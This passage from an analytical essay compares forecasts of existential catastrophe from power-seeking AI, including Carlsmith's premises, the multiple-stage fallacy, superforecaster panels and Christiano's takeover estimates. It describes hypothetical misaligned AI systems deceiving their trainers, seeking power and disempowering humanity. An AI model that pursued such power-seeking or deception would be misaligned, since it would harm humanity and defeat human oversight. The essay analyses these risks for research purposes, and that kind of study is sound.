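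The comparison with bank robbery has a similar weakness. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about other people, and the alignment premise is about whether developers can reliably make AI systems care in that way.

Carlsmith's argument also doesn't depend on all of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His disempowerment premise counts the combined effect of many systems, so no single system has to have the goal of disempowering humanity. In one of the scenarios he considers most likely, misaligned systems around the world gain power in different ways over perhaps less than five years, without a coordinated rebellion. Thorstad could reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that society usually keeps power-seeking organisations under control.

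The reply explains how power-seeking could survive careful training but doesn't show that it will. Carlsmith admits that his account of deception is "a pretty specific kind of story" and that we don't know whether training would produce such an objective, so Thorstad is right to ask for more evidence. But to justify 0.1%, Thorstad would need to be almost certain that the story is false, and he claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

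His doubts about whether AI systems would seek total control give little support to his 0.1% for alignment difficulty, because a system that seeks even modest power in unintended ways counts as practically PS-misaligned. They bear more directly on the disempowerment premise, to which he gave 0.5%, because a system could seek power and do great damage without wanting to rule the world.

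## What the number and direction of premises do to the answer

Thorstad's total is tiny because he gave two of the premises tiny probabilities. But multiplying many premises can also give a low total when each probability looks moderate, and some reviewers suspected that Carlsmith's 5% was too low for this reason. Yudkowsky describes the alleged error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, where someone lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is far too low.

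His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. By March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, is more cautious. It accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable in 2015 and objects mainly to the 25%. This is only one forecast, and the critics chose it after it had started to go wrong.

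The name "multiple-stage fallacy" covers three claims. People underestimate the probability of later premises because they don't fully imagine the earlier ones coming true. People avoid extreme probabilities, so each added premise lowers the product. The event can also happen even if one of the premises is false. A careful forecaster could in principle avoid the first two errors, but the product would still leave out any way the event could happen without every premise being true.

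### Failing to update

Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether society will handle AI recklessly or carefully, and considers each equally likely. If society is reckless, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true. If it is careful, each has a 10% chance. Each premise taken alone therefore has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The right answer is the average of the reckless and careful products:

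(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 0.365

This is almost three times as high. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89%, because each premise that comes true is more evidence that society is reckless. A forecaster who understood this but raised each later premise only to 65% would get 21% for all three together.

Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake even when they know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. He also cites Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman (2016) replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. But he concedes that such estimates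 deserve less trust because it is hard to fully take in an imagined surprise.

Kaufman still recommends the method. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, and he says it works much better than guessing the overall rate. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project, who recalled that the top forecasters used it all the time. In both cases people can check their predictions and improve, but nobody can measure how often a trillion-dollar AI failure leads to disempowerment.

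In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggests reducing this bias by making a shared cause its own premise. For instance, if Trump's skill as a campaigner affects every stage, a forecaster should estimate that skill directly. Possible shared causes for AI takeover include sudden growth in capabilities and general incompetence in society. But Carlsmith doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon APS systems arrive or how well society responds. He is more willing to revise his answer on disempowerment, because trillion-dollar failures and total loss of control might occur together more often than he had assumed.

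### Avoiding extreme probabilities

Someone who never assigns a step more than 95% will underestimate even a certain event if it has enough steps. With ten steps, the product is at most 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a limit of 90% per step, it is at most about 35%.

Kaufman found a similar problem in the first version of his cryonics estimate. It had so many catch-all categories for "other" failures that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later cut them back.

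Soares points out that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain may drift towards 50% for every premise. Six premises at 50% multiply to 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%. He finds it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, close to their geometric mean. The closeness is weak evidence of such drift, since Carlsmith's answers ran from 40% to 95% and he gave reasons for each.

A better test is to give one person a long and a short version of the same argument. Carlsmith's appendix has a three-premise version, in which he gives 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty without assuming strong incentives, and 20% for everything from deployment to existential catastrophe. Soares used this version for his main estimate and later made quick estimates for all six premises of the longer version.

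| Person | Product of three premises | Product of six premises | Headline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 4.6% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Soares | 77% | 69% | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | – | 44% | 65% |

Carlsmith's estimate hardly changes when he uses three premises instead of six. The three-premise version should give a slightly higher number, because it also counts catastrophes that happen without strong incentives, but his number is slightly lower. So there is no sign that the extra premises lowered his total. However, he says he had "gotten used to thinking in terms of the six premises", and he tried to make his probabilities consistent across versions, so the exercise was unlikely to reveal a bias.

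Soares's total falls by about a tenth when he uses six premises. He had predicted that it would fall, so this isn't a blind test either. If Carlsmith's six-premise result were too low by the same proportion, the corrected figure would be 5.7%. The bias could be larger for Carlsmith, whose answers had more room to rise, but Soares's experiment gives no reason to think the bias explains most of the gap between their estimates.

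Kokotajlo has the largest gap, in percentage points, between the product of his answers and his headline estimate. He cited the multiple-stage fallacy and also argued for giving some weight to pessimists' views. If he kept his 77% for timelines, his other five answers would need to average about 97% instead of 89% to produce his headline 65%. Few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart when thinking about AI in 2070, yet the difference raises the product by half.

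Catastrophes outside the chain shouldn't explain this gap, because Open Philanthropy's form covered only scenarios in which all six premises are true. Unless Kokotajlo was answering a broader question, at least one of his premise probabilities was too low by his own judgment. We can't tell which one from his headline estimate.

Garfinkel used the product, 0.4%, as his headline estimate, but later said it had surprised him and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that the number of premises had biased his answer. Kokotajlo's hunch was also higher than his product. The fallacy would cause this gap, but so would a tendency to overrate vivid disasters, which multiplying the premises would correct. The superforecasters' survey later included a question about the fallacy.

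In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah says he put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. This suggests that Carlsmith's result isn't peculiar to him, but any bias caused by the argument's length could have affected both estimates.

Carlsmith replies to the general criticism that an argument with too few premises can hide how many things have to happen. His example is a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The parts of that prediction should be considered separately. A forecast about technology can contain as many conditions without looking so absurd. He thinks an argument for AI takeover needs at least three claims: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and lose control. Reasonable people can doubt each for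 different reasons. He suggests that splitting his argument into more premises might expose further conditions.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right

In Carlsmith's chain, several things must go wrong to cause a catastrophe. He wrote his positively worded versions in case readers gave low probabilities to any claim just to seem sceptical. In the shorter one, there is a 35% chance that people can't build APS systems by 2070. If they can, there is a 65% chance that aligned systems aren't much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones. If aligned systems are much harder to build, there is an 80% chance that the misaligned ones don't cause an existential catastrophe. Together these give humanity about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

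Soares objects that the positive version still lets humanity survive if any one thing goes right. A forecaster who gave each step 50% would get an 87.5% chance of survival from three steps and more than 98% from six. He thinks survival instead requires several things to go right together. His example has three requirements with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he says aren't his own estimates. Together they leave a 22.5% chance of survival, so moderate-looking answers can produce a high risk as easily as a low one.

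In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022, posting as So8res) describes what he thinks has to go right. The world needs a workable way to use AGI to prevent disaster, and at least one leading organisation needs enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal alignment problem early enough to solve it. The organisation also has to distinguish real solutions from fake ones under heavy pressure, without leaking the technology. He puts the chance of ruin from AGI in our lifetimes above 90%. This estimate isn't directly comparable with one for APS systems by 2070.

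He admits that multiplying these requirements together would be the same fallacy in reverse. A society that can solve one problem is more likely to solve the others, and a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. He adds that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. The length of his list therefore matters much less, and his estimate depends mainly on his low opinion of that competence, which he supports by citing the American government's response to Covid-19.

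His arithmetic also depends on survival requiring every item. Carlsmith replied to the earlier three-part illustration that humanity would surely have some chance of surviving even if not all three parts held. The commenter titotal makes a related objection, that So8res assumes without saying so that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If the AI might lose, humanity could survive despite failing at alignment.

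Counting many routes to disaster can also create an error. The forum user TFD, in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes makes the total much too high. If ten non-overlapping routes each have a 2% chance but a forecaster gives each 5%, the total is 50% instead of 20%. TFD says people seldom do this sum explicitly and are more likely just to call the case disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

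Lifland agrees with Soares that the direction of the argument matters, but makes the more specific complaint that Carlsmith should spend more time on how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Players of strategy board games often think this way, aiming for a position from which they are confident of winning. For AI, such a position might include an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with well-behaved non-APS systems watching for dangerous AI systems.

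Asking how catastrophe happens encourages forecasters to picture particular AI systems and judge whether those systems will disempower humanity, while asking how to reach safety draws their attention to everyone who might deploy a dangerous system. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, each developer would look fairly safe, but there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them would deploy a dangerous system. Lifland expects forecasters who overlook how these risks add up to give probabilities that are too low, especially if they are already reluctant to give very high ones.

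Carlsmith agrees that reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems is important. But he thinks asking about the chance of a good future would be too broad, because it would bring in human misuse of AI, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepts that the wider question is harder, but still wants to know which states would be stable enough to prevent catastrophe. Lifland's 30% estimate comes from multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises, so it doesn't show how much his preferred question would raise an estimate.

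### Routes outside the chain

Even if every probability in Carlsmith's product were right, the product would be a lower bound on the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because it omits some routes to one. He thinks the last three premises exclude few routes, since almost any such catastrophe would involve enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity. In most of the omitted routes he has in mind, one of the earlier premises is false.

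| Premise that could be false | How catastrophe could still happen |
|---|---|
| Timelines | AI systems that don't meet the APS definition seek power |
| Incentives | People build and deploy dangerous APS systems anyway, perhaps out of scientific curiosity |
| Alignment difficulty | People unintentionally deploy a misaligned system that wasn't attractive to use, or alignment is fairly easy and they still get it wrong |

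Carlsmith added one or two percentage points for these routes, which is a sixth of the resulting 6% or two-sevenths of the resulting 7%. In his discussion with critics, he doubted that omitted routes would account for more than half of the risk. If they accounted for half, his original total would have been about 10%.

Lifland gave 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, compared with 30% for the chain of premises. Omitted routes in Carlsmith's sense can't account for all of the extra 5 to 10 points, because the broader question also covers catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI.

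The right correction for omitted routes depends on the system class, because a wider class leaves less danger outside the chain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures end in catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Strategically superhuman agents, the narrower class described earlier, cause 50 of these, weaker APS systems cause 35, and AI systems outside the APS class cause 15. For simplicity, suppose also that each chain captures every catastrophe caused by its own class.

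A chain about strategically superhuman agents would give 5% when the full risk is 10%, and a chain about all APS systems would give 8.5%. The forecaster therefore needs to add five percentage points to the narrower estimate but only one and a half to the wider one. Adding Carlsmith's one or two points to both would be about right for APS systems but would leave the narrower estimate at 6% or 7%.

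## Superforecasters on two system classes: APS systems and AGI

Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave estimates for only one class of system, so their answers can't show how much the estimates depend on the class. A later panel of superforecasters answered questions about two classes. Their median estimate was 1% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 under Carlsmith's six premises, and 6% for a catastrophe by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. The change of class explains only a small part of this difference.

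### The panel's answers

The philanthropic FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022. When its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed later that year, Open Philanthropy took over and gave Good Judgment, a forecasting company, a $231,000 contract. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, filled in almost the same form as the earlier reviewers.

The superforecasters worked alone at first. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could work as a team and challenge one another, and more superforecasters joined. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

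| Premise | Working alone, September 2022 | Final medians, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Product of the six | 0.9% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Headline estimate | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

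The product of the medians fell between the two rounds, while the median headline estimate rose. This would be odd for one person but can easily happen in a group, because the forecaster with the median estimate for one premise may not have the median estimate for another.

Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. The first gives them 90% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 50% to both. Their products are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each premise is 50%, so multiplying the medians gives 25%, which is too high. Multiplying medians can also give a figure that is too low. If the forecasters instead give 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%, the median product is 18%, but the product of the medians is 4%.

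The final medians multiply to 0.2%, below the 1% headline estimate. This may be partly because a product of medians can differ from the median of each forecaster's own product. In the 2022 round, the first was 0.9% and the second about 0.14%. Some forecasters may also have given headline estimates higher than the product of their answers, as the multiple-stage fallacy would lead us to expect. One did so in 2022, with answers that multiply to 0.4% and a headline estimate of 15%, the highest on the panel. The final medians alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so the 1% is a better summary of the panel's overall view than the 0.2%.

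### Where the panel disagreed with Carlsmith

The panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Its final medians for them multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. After the fourth premise, the panel's product is about 10% and Carlsmith's is 13.5%, so they nearly agree about the chance that misaligned AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage. They disagree mostly about what would happen next. After the disempowerment premise, the panel's product falls to 0.5% and Carlsmith's to 5.4%. These products have the weakness described above, but rounding or a slightly unusual median would not explain a difference this large.

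A looser reading of "APS system" could explain some of this pattern. Dividing the panel's 1% by its 80% for timelines yields a rough estimate of 1.25% given feasibility, compared with Carlsmith's 8%. Suppose the panel also counted weaker, harmless systems, and gave the systems Carlsmith had in mind only a 40% chance of existing by 2070. Then half of the futures it counted as containing APS systems would contain only harmless ones. If the panel otherwise agreed with Carlsmith about the danger, its estimate given feasibility would be about 4%, more than three times the actual 1.25%.

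The medians don't show why the panel expected humanity to recover from such serious failures. Aschenbrenner, who wasn't on the panel, was also optimistic about recovery, and his *Alignment report reviewer questions* describes one way it could happen. A misaligned system does something frightening, but people shut it down. They then agree to a moratorium on similar systems and use narrower AI to help solve the alignment problem.

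Carlsmith replied that help from early, less dangerous systems is one of the main ways things could go well. But he thought it would be risky to count on a worldwide moratorium on a profitable industry. He also suspected that few systems would be dangerous enough to provoke a moratorium but too weak to take over. Controlling computing hardware might not stop an existing system either, because running a system takes much less computing power than training it. These doubts matter for the panel's 5% estimate, which implies a 95% chance that humanity would avoid permanent disempowerment even after power-seeking AI had done a trillion dollars of damage.

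### A partly ethical premise

The median forecast for the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, fell from 76.5% to a final 40%, but forecasters were sharply divided. Of the twenty who gave a single number in the first round, nine put the chance at 95% or more and seven at 20% or less. With so few answers in between, a few new or changed forecasts could move the median a long way, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that most of the panel changed their minds.

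Some of the low answers may be mistakes. One forecaster gave 0.1% to both disempowerment and catastrophe. Taken literally, the second answer means the forecaster was nearly certain that humanity could permanently lose all power without its future being drastically worse. The forecaster may instead have been estimating the probability of the whole chain of events, as Anonymous 2 perhaps did in the earlier reviews.

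But people can also disagree about this premise without misreading it. Two forecasters could expect the same future, in which AI systems govern the world and pursue their own projects, and disagree about how much of value humanity had lost. A good record of predicting elections or wars doesn't make someone an authority on that. Carlsmith considers the premise substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it.

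The premise is only partly ethical, because its truth also depends on what the AI systems would do with their power. A reader can still accept the panel's forecasts about events and replace its 40% with Carlsmith's 95%. If the headline estimate rose in proportion, it would go from 1% to about 2.4%. Most of the disagreement with Carlsmith would remain, and would be about whether AI systems would take over at all.

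### How much Carlsmith changed his mind

Carlsmith shifted only somewhat toward the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider AI less dangerous than he does. He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven.

He still accepted that the panel's lower numbers should make him less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried. How much less depends on how surprising the numbers were, and he thought he would have expected low ones. He also conceded that successful forecasters may be especially good at weighing considerations. This weakens his reason for discounting them, because a forecaster could have that skill and still write an unpersuasive review.

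In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers on 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. This gives no general reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk to the experts' higher ones. It is also limited evidence of how well either group can forecast events in 2070.

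### One forecaster, two definitions

One superforecaster, listed as an AI expert, answered each question about Carlsmith's premises twice, once under each of two definitions of strategic awareness. The paired answers isolate the effect of the definition unusually well because the person, deadline and outcome stayed the same. Carlsmith later averaged each pair in the published data because the double answers were distorting the panel's medians.

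The averages were 91.5% for timelines, 89% for incentives, 49% for alignment difficulty, 0.054% for high-impact failures, 29% for disempowerment and 78% for catastrophe. The headline estimates averaged 0.1%.

An average limits how far apart the two answers behind it can be, even though it doesn't reveal them. No probability can exceed 100%, so two timelines answers that average 91.5% must both be at least 83%. The forecaster therefore thought people would very probably be able to build APS systems by 2070 under either definition. Neither answer on high-impact failures can be above 0.108%, twice the average. Even if the forecaster gave the highest answer the average allows on every premise under one definition, those six answers would multiply to only about 0.06%.

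The definition could still have made a large relative difference. An average of 0.054% on high-impact failures could come from answers of 0.1% and 0.008%, or from two answers of 0.054%. But this forecaster's answer could not have been close to Carlsmith's 5% under either definition. We can't infer from one person's answers how much the wording affected everyone else, but this forecaster took the ambiguity seriously and remained very optimistic under both readings.

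### From APS systems to AGI

On the supplementary questions, which were about AGI, the panel's final median forecasts were a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, the panel gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction, or drastically curtail humanity's potential, by 2200.

Carlsmith points out that forecasts of 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems by the same date are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether that difference justifies so large a gap.

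The supplementary question about catastrophe differs from the main one in its class, its deadline and the outcomes it covers.

| | Main question | Supplementary question |
|---|---|---|
| System class | APS systems feasible by 2070 | AGI existing by 2070 |
| Deadline for the catastrophe | 2070 | 2200 |
| What counts | Existential catastrophe with all six premises true | Extinction or drastically curtailed potential through loss of control of AGI |
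| Chance of the systems | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of catastrophe given the systems | 1% / 80% = 1.25% | 6% |
| Chance of both | 1% | 40% × 6% = 2.4% |

If we treat the medians as one person's answers, switching from APS systems to AGI can at most double the original 1.25%, as long as the deadline and the outcome stay the same. That person gives a 1% chance to the catastrophe in the main question and a 40% chance to AGI by 2070. Even if every one of those catastrophes happened in a future with AGI, their probability given AGI would be 1% divided by 40%, or 2.5%. At least 3.5 percentage points of the 6% must therefore come from the later deadline, the wider outcome or inconsistent answers, so the two figures don't show that the panel considered AGI almost five times as dangerous as APS systems.

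The overall probabilities lead to the same conclusion. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 24 have AGI by 2070 and a catastrophe by 2200. At most ten of these catastrophes can count in the main question, so at least 14 must happen after 2070 or by a route that doesn't satisfy all six premises. The later deadline could easily add several, because a system built in 2065 has 135 years to cause a catastrophe that counts in the supplementary question, compared with five years in the main one.

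The wider outcome probably adds fewer. If routes outside the chain raised the panel's total by the same proportion as Carlsmith's one or two extra points raised his 5%, they would account for two to four of the 14 futures. The other ten to twelve would have to come from catastrophes after 2070, or from forecasters whose answers to the two questions were inconsistent. The published medians are not enough to tell which.

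The 2.4% leaves out any AGI that first appears after 2070, so it isn't the panel's total for loss of control by 2200 either. It is the product of two separate medians, 40% and 6%, so it is only a rough guide to the probability a typical forecaster would have given to both events happening.

### How much the panel and the wording matter

Other superforecasters were much less confident that AGI would arrive by 2070. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report a survey of participants in the 2022 tournament. The survey defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or bring about a comparably profound transformation. The 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 13%, about a third of the Good Judgment panel's 40%. Multiplying this 13% by the panel's 6% would give 0.8% instead of 2.4%, but would combine the views of two different groups.

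The same 78 people gave only a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year. During the tournament, superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. That is higher than the survey's 13% for AGI by 2070, although the date is twenty years earlier. Part of the difference may come from the conditions, since the tournament rewarded accuracy and had teams discuss the questions, while the survey did neither. The Bostrom question also had fewer respondents. But the threefold difference between AGI and transformative AI comes from a single survey, so it is better evidence that forecasts depend on the milestone.

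Groups of superforecasters also differ about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants. A sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while a group of concerned experts put it at 20%. The sceptics' estimate is about an eighth of the Good Judgment panel's 1%, even though it covers thirty more years and doesn't require Carlsmith's six premises. The project deliberately brought together people with opposing views on AI, so its sceptics are a poor guide to what superforecasters in general believe.

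### The Future Fund's question

The wording of the supplementary questions closely follows propositions that the Future Fund published in 2022. The fund offered prizes for arguments that changed its views about AI, and Nick Beckstead, who worked there, supplied the starting probabilities. He gave a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its potential through loss of control of AGI, assuming people developed AGI by 2070. The proposition set no deadline for the catastrophe. An argument that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would have won $500,000, but the fund's collapse made it very unlikely that anyone would be paid.

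Beckstead also gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. He said AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in a given year at the start of the period as at the end. If the yearly probability declines in a straight line, the chance of AGI by 2070 is about 41%, and the chance by 2043 matches his 20%.

His timing estimates were therefore very close to those of the superforecasters, who gave 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. But his estimate of the danger was two and a half times theirs. The open-ended deadline can explain this difference only if he expected much of the risk to come after 2200. Otherwise, the comparison suggests that they disagreed about whether humans would keep control of AGI.

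Multiplying the 41% by Beckstead's 15% gives about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and catastrophe follows at some point. Beckstead thought Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises were reasonable and his total perhaps somewhat low. Their overall numbers are close, even though Beckstead's 15% looks much more pessimistic than Carlsmith's 8% given feasibility. Much of the difference between the 15% and the 8% could come from Beckstead naming a class of systems that he thought less likely to arrive by 2070.

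The fund counts AGI as having arrived when, for every human who can do a job, some computer program can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. Different programs can do different jobs, so no single system has to be general. AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree also counts, and causing human extinction or drastically limiting humanity's potential automatically meets that standard. A narrow system that couldn't replace most workers would therefore count as AGI under this definition if it destroyed humanity.

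The fund's definition includes catastrophes caused by weaker systems, which estimates for a named class normally leave out, but this also raises the conditional probability. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 futures contain AI that can replace human labour, and 24 of those 400 (6%) end in catastrophe. In another six futures, weaker AI causes a catastrophe before 2070. The fund's definition adds those six to both the futures with AGI and the catastrophes. The probability becomes 30 in 406, or 7.4%, even though no system is judged to be more dangerous than before.

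### Open Philanthropy's question

After the fund's collapse, Open Philanthropy (2023) held a smaller contest of the same kind. It asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system, again assuming that people developed AGI by 2070 and setting no deadline for the catastrophe. The anonymous judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, estimated this probability at between about 5% and about 50%. Their estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

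Open Philanthropy defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less. This definition concerns what the technology can do, so AI could meet it before transforming anything. In that respect, it is closer to Carlsmith's feasibility premise than the Future Fund's definition is. But the contest was also open to essays about related ideas such as transformative AI and human-level AI, so the judges may not all have had the same threshold in mind.

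Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

The superforecasters' 6% is close to the lowest estimate among the judges, and Beckstead's 15% falls well inside their range. Differences in definition could explain the whole tenfold range only if the judge at 50% was picturing a class that the judge at 5% thought only a tenth as likely to exist, given AGI by 2070. The contest's definition is loose, but it requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work, so it allows much less variation than a class that includes an AI that is superhuman only at hacking.

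## Christiano's split between the first powerful AI and its successors

Christiano splits his 22% probability of takeover into 15% for takeover by the AI that people build and 7% for takeover by something that AI builds later. The superforecasters and Open Philanthropy's judges each gave a single probability for loss of control over AGI, covering both cases.

### The whole tree

His figures for mass death (20%) and an irreversibly ruined future (46%) both overlap with the 22%, so the tree is easier to follow as separate branches.

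| Branch | Probability | Part of the 22% for takeover? | Part of the 46% for a ruined future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Later systems, built by AI, take over | 7% | Yes | Yes |
| Most humans die for reasons other than takeover | 9% | No | Yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No |

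Christiano gives a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI. This combines the 9% in the table with 11% for deaths caused by takeover, which the top two rows already include. He doesn't say how the 11% divides between those rows. By "most" he means more than half, and he says the probability is fairly close to the average share of humanity he expects to die.

The 9% covers disasters such as a more destructive war, either as a direct result of building AI or during the rapid change soon afterwards. When he adds up the probability of a ruined future, he counts all of these as human extinction, which he admits is imprecise. If humanity recovered from a third of them, his 46% total would fall to 43%.

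His examples for the other 15% are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also separate AI takeover from destructive technologies, concentrated power and value lock-in. In a podcast interview, Christiano told Filan (2021) he worried that once AI does much of the world's thinking, human values might change in ways that people today would reject. People with the changed values would be content, so nobody would be in a position to notice the mistake and try again.

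The remaining 54% includes some bad futures. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* describes one in which an immortal dictator uses AI to rule for a thousand years before humanity recovers. That future isn't irreversibly ruined, but few people would want to rush towards it.

### Where the boundary lies

Christiano's 15% is for takeover by systems that humans build, but he adds in brackets that it includes anything that happens before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete. If AI did most of the design work on a new system while human researchers were still useful, it would be hard to say who had built it, but a takeover by that system would still count towards the 15%. The boundary therefore depends more on the stage of technological development than on who built the system.

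Human labour won't become obsolete all at once, either. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an October 2023 interview, Christiano told Patel that AI wages would be high relative to human wages well before AI could do everything a human can. A takeover between those two points could belong to either branch of his split.

He expects this period to be short. In the interview with Filan, his best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes humans obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it would take only a month. In that case, the two branches could separate events only weeks apart, and people would have almost no time to use the earlier systems to prepare for the later ones.

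Christiano already made this distinction in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, would consider it their job to ensure that an AI system never builds a hostile successor. Christiano blamed such a successor on the AI that built it. He argued that this AI would be much smarter than us and would have had a reasonable opportunity to solve the problem, so research done now is less likely to make the difference.

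Christiano wanted to leave the AI systems that come after us in roughly as good a position as we are. Those systems might align their successors, or agree among themselves not to build anything more dangerous. This is also why he gives a separate estimate for takeover by human-built AI. He says that estimate, 15%, is the only one of his figures really related to his day job. He doesn't recommend deferring to him on it, and recommends deferring to him even less on the others.

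### What the split implies about capability

Human-built AI accounts for 15 of the 22 percentage points in Christiano's takeover estimate, or about two-thirds. He therefore thinks a takeover would more likely come from systems that can replace human workers, or nearly can, than from the far more intelligent systems that might follow.

The typical bad scenario he described to Patel fits this. AI systems run businesses that deal mostly with other AI systems, and people can judge them only by results, such as whether they made money. People understand less and less of what is happening. When something visibly bad happens, people can't switch the systems off, perhaps because their country is at war and its enemies are using AI too. No single system has to be much more intelligent than a person. Christiano told Filan that the situation was like having ten bad employees for every human.

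The 15% still covers a wide range of capability, from a few systems that escape and take over while AI is in limited use to systems that take over when they already do nearly all the world's work. Christiano doesn't divide the figure further, so we can't tell from it how capable he thinks a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

Successors can take over only if human-built AI hasn't already done so, which leaves 85% of futures. Christiano's 7% for successors is therefore about 8% of the futures in which they could take over. In many of those futures, people would have capable AI systems working for them, so the lower figure doesn't mean that he considers successors safer in themselves. He told Filan that the transition will go well only if some AI systems are looking out for human interests. A commenter on *The Problem*, an online essay about AI takeover, similarly argues that if AI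 about as good as humans at software engineering and every remote job exists for several years before wildly superhuman AI, the superhuman AI will arrive in a crucially different world from ours.

The two-thirds figure also applies only to takeover. Another 24 points of the 46% come from mass death without takeover and from other ways of ruining the future, and Christiano doesn't say how much of this comes after human labour is obsolete. If all of it did, 31 points would come after human labour is obsolete and only 15 before. Someone trying to reduce the chance of a ruined future of any kind would then have good reason to look beyond the systems that humans build.

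Christiano is reluctant to blame these later disasters on AI. If change is very fast, a war that would once have taken centuries to develop might come within a few years, and it would look to us as if AI had started it. He told Filan that blaming AI for such a war would be like calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution, which he considers reasonable. But he sees such dangers mainly as problems for the later civilisation, which AI systems would largely run.

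### How the tree differs from a premise chain

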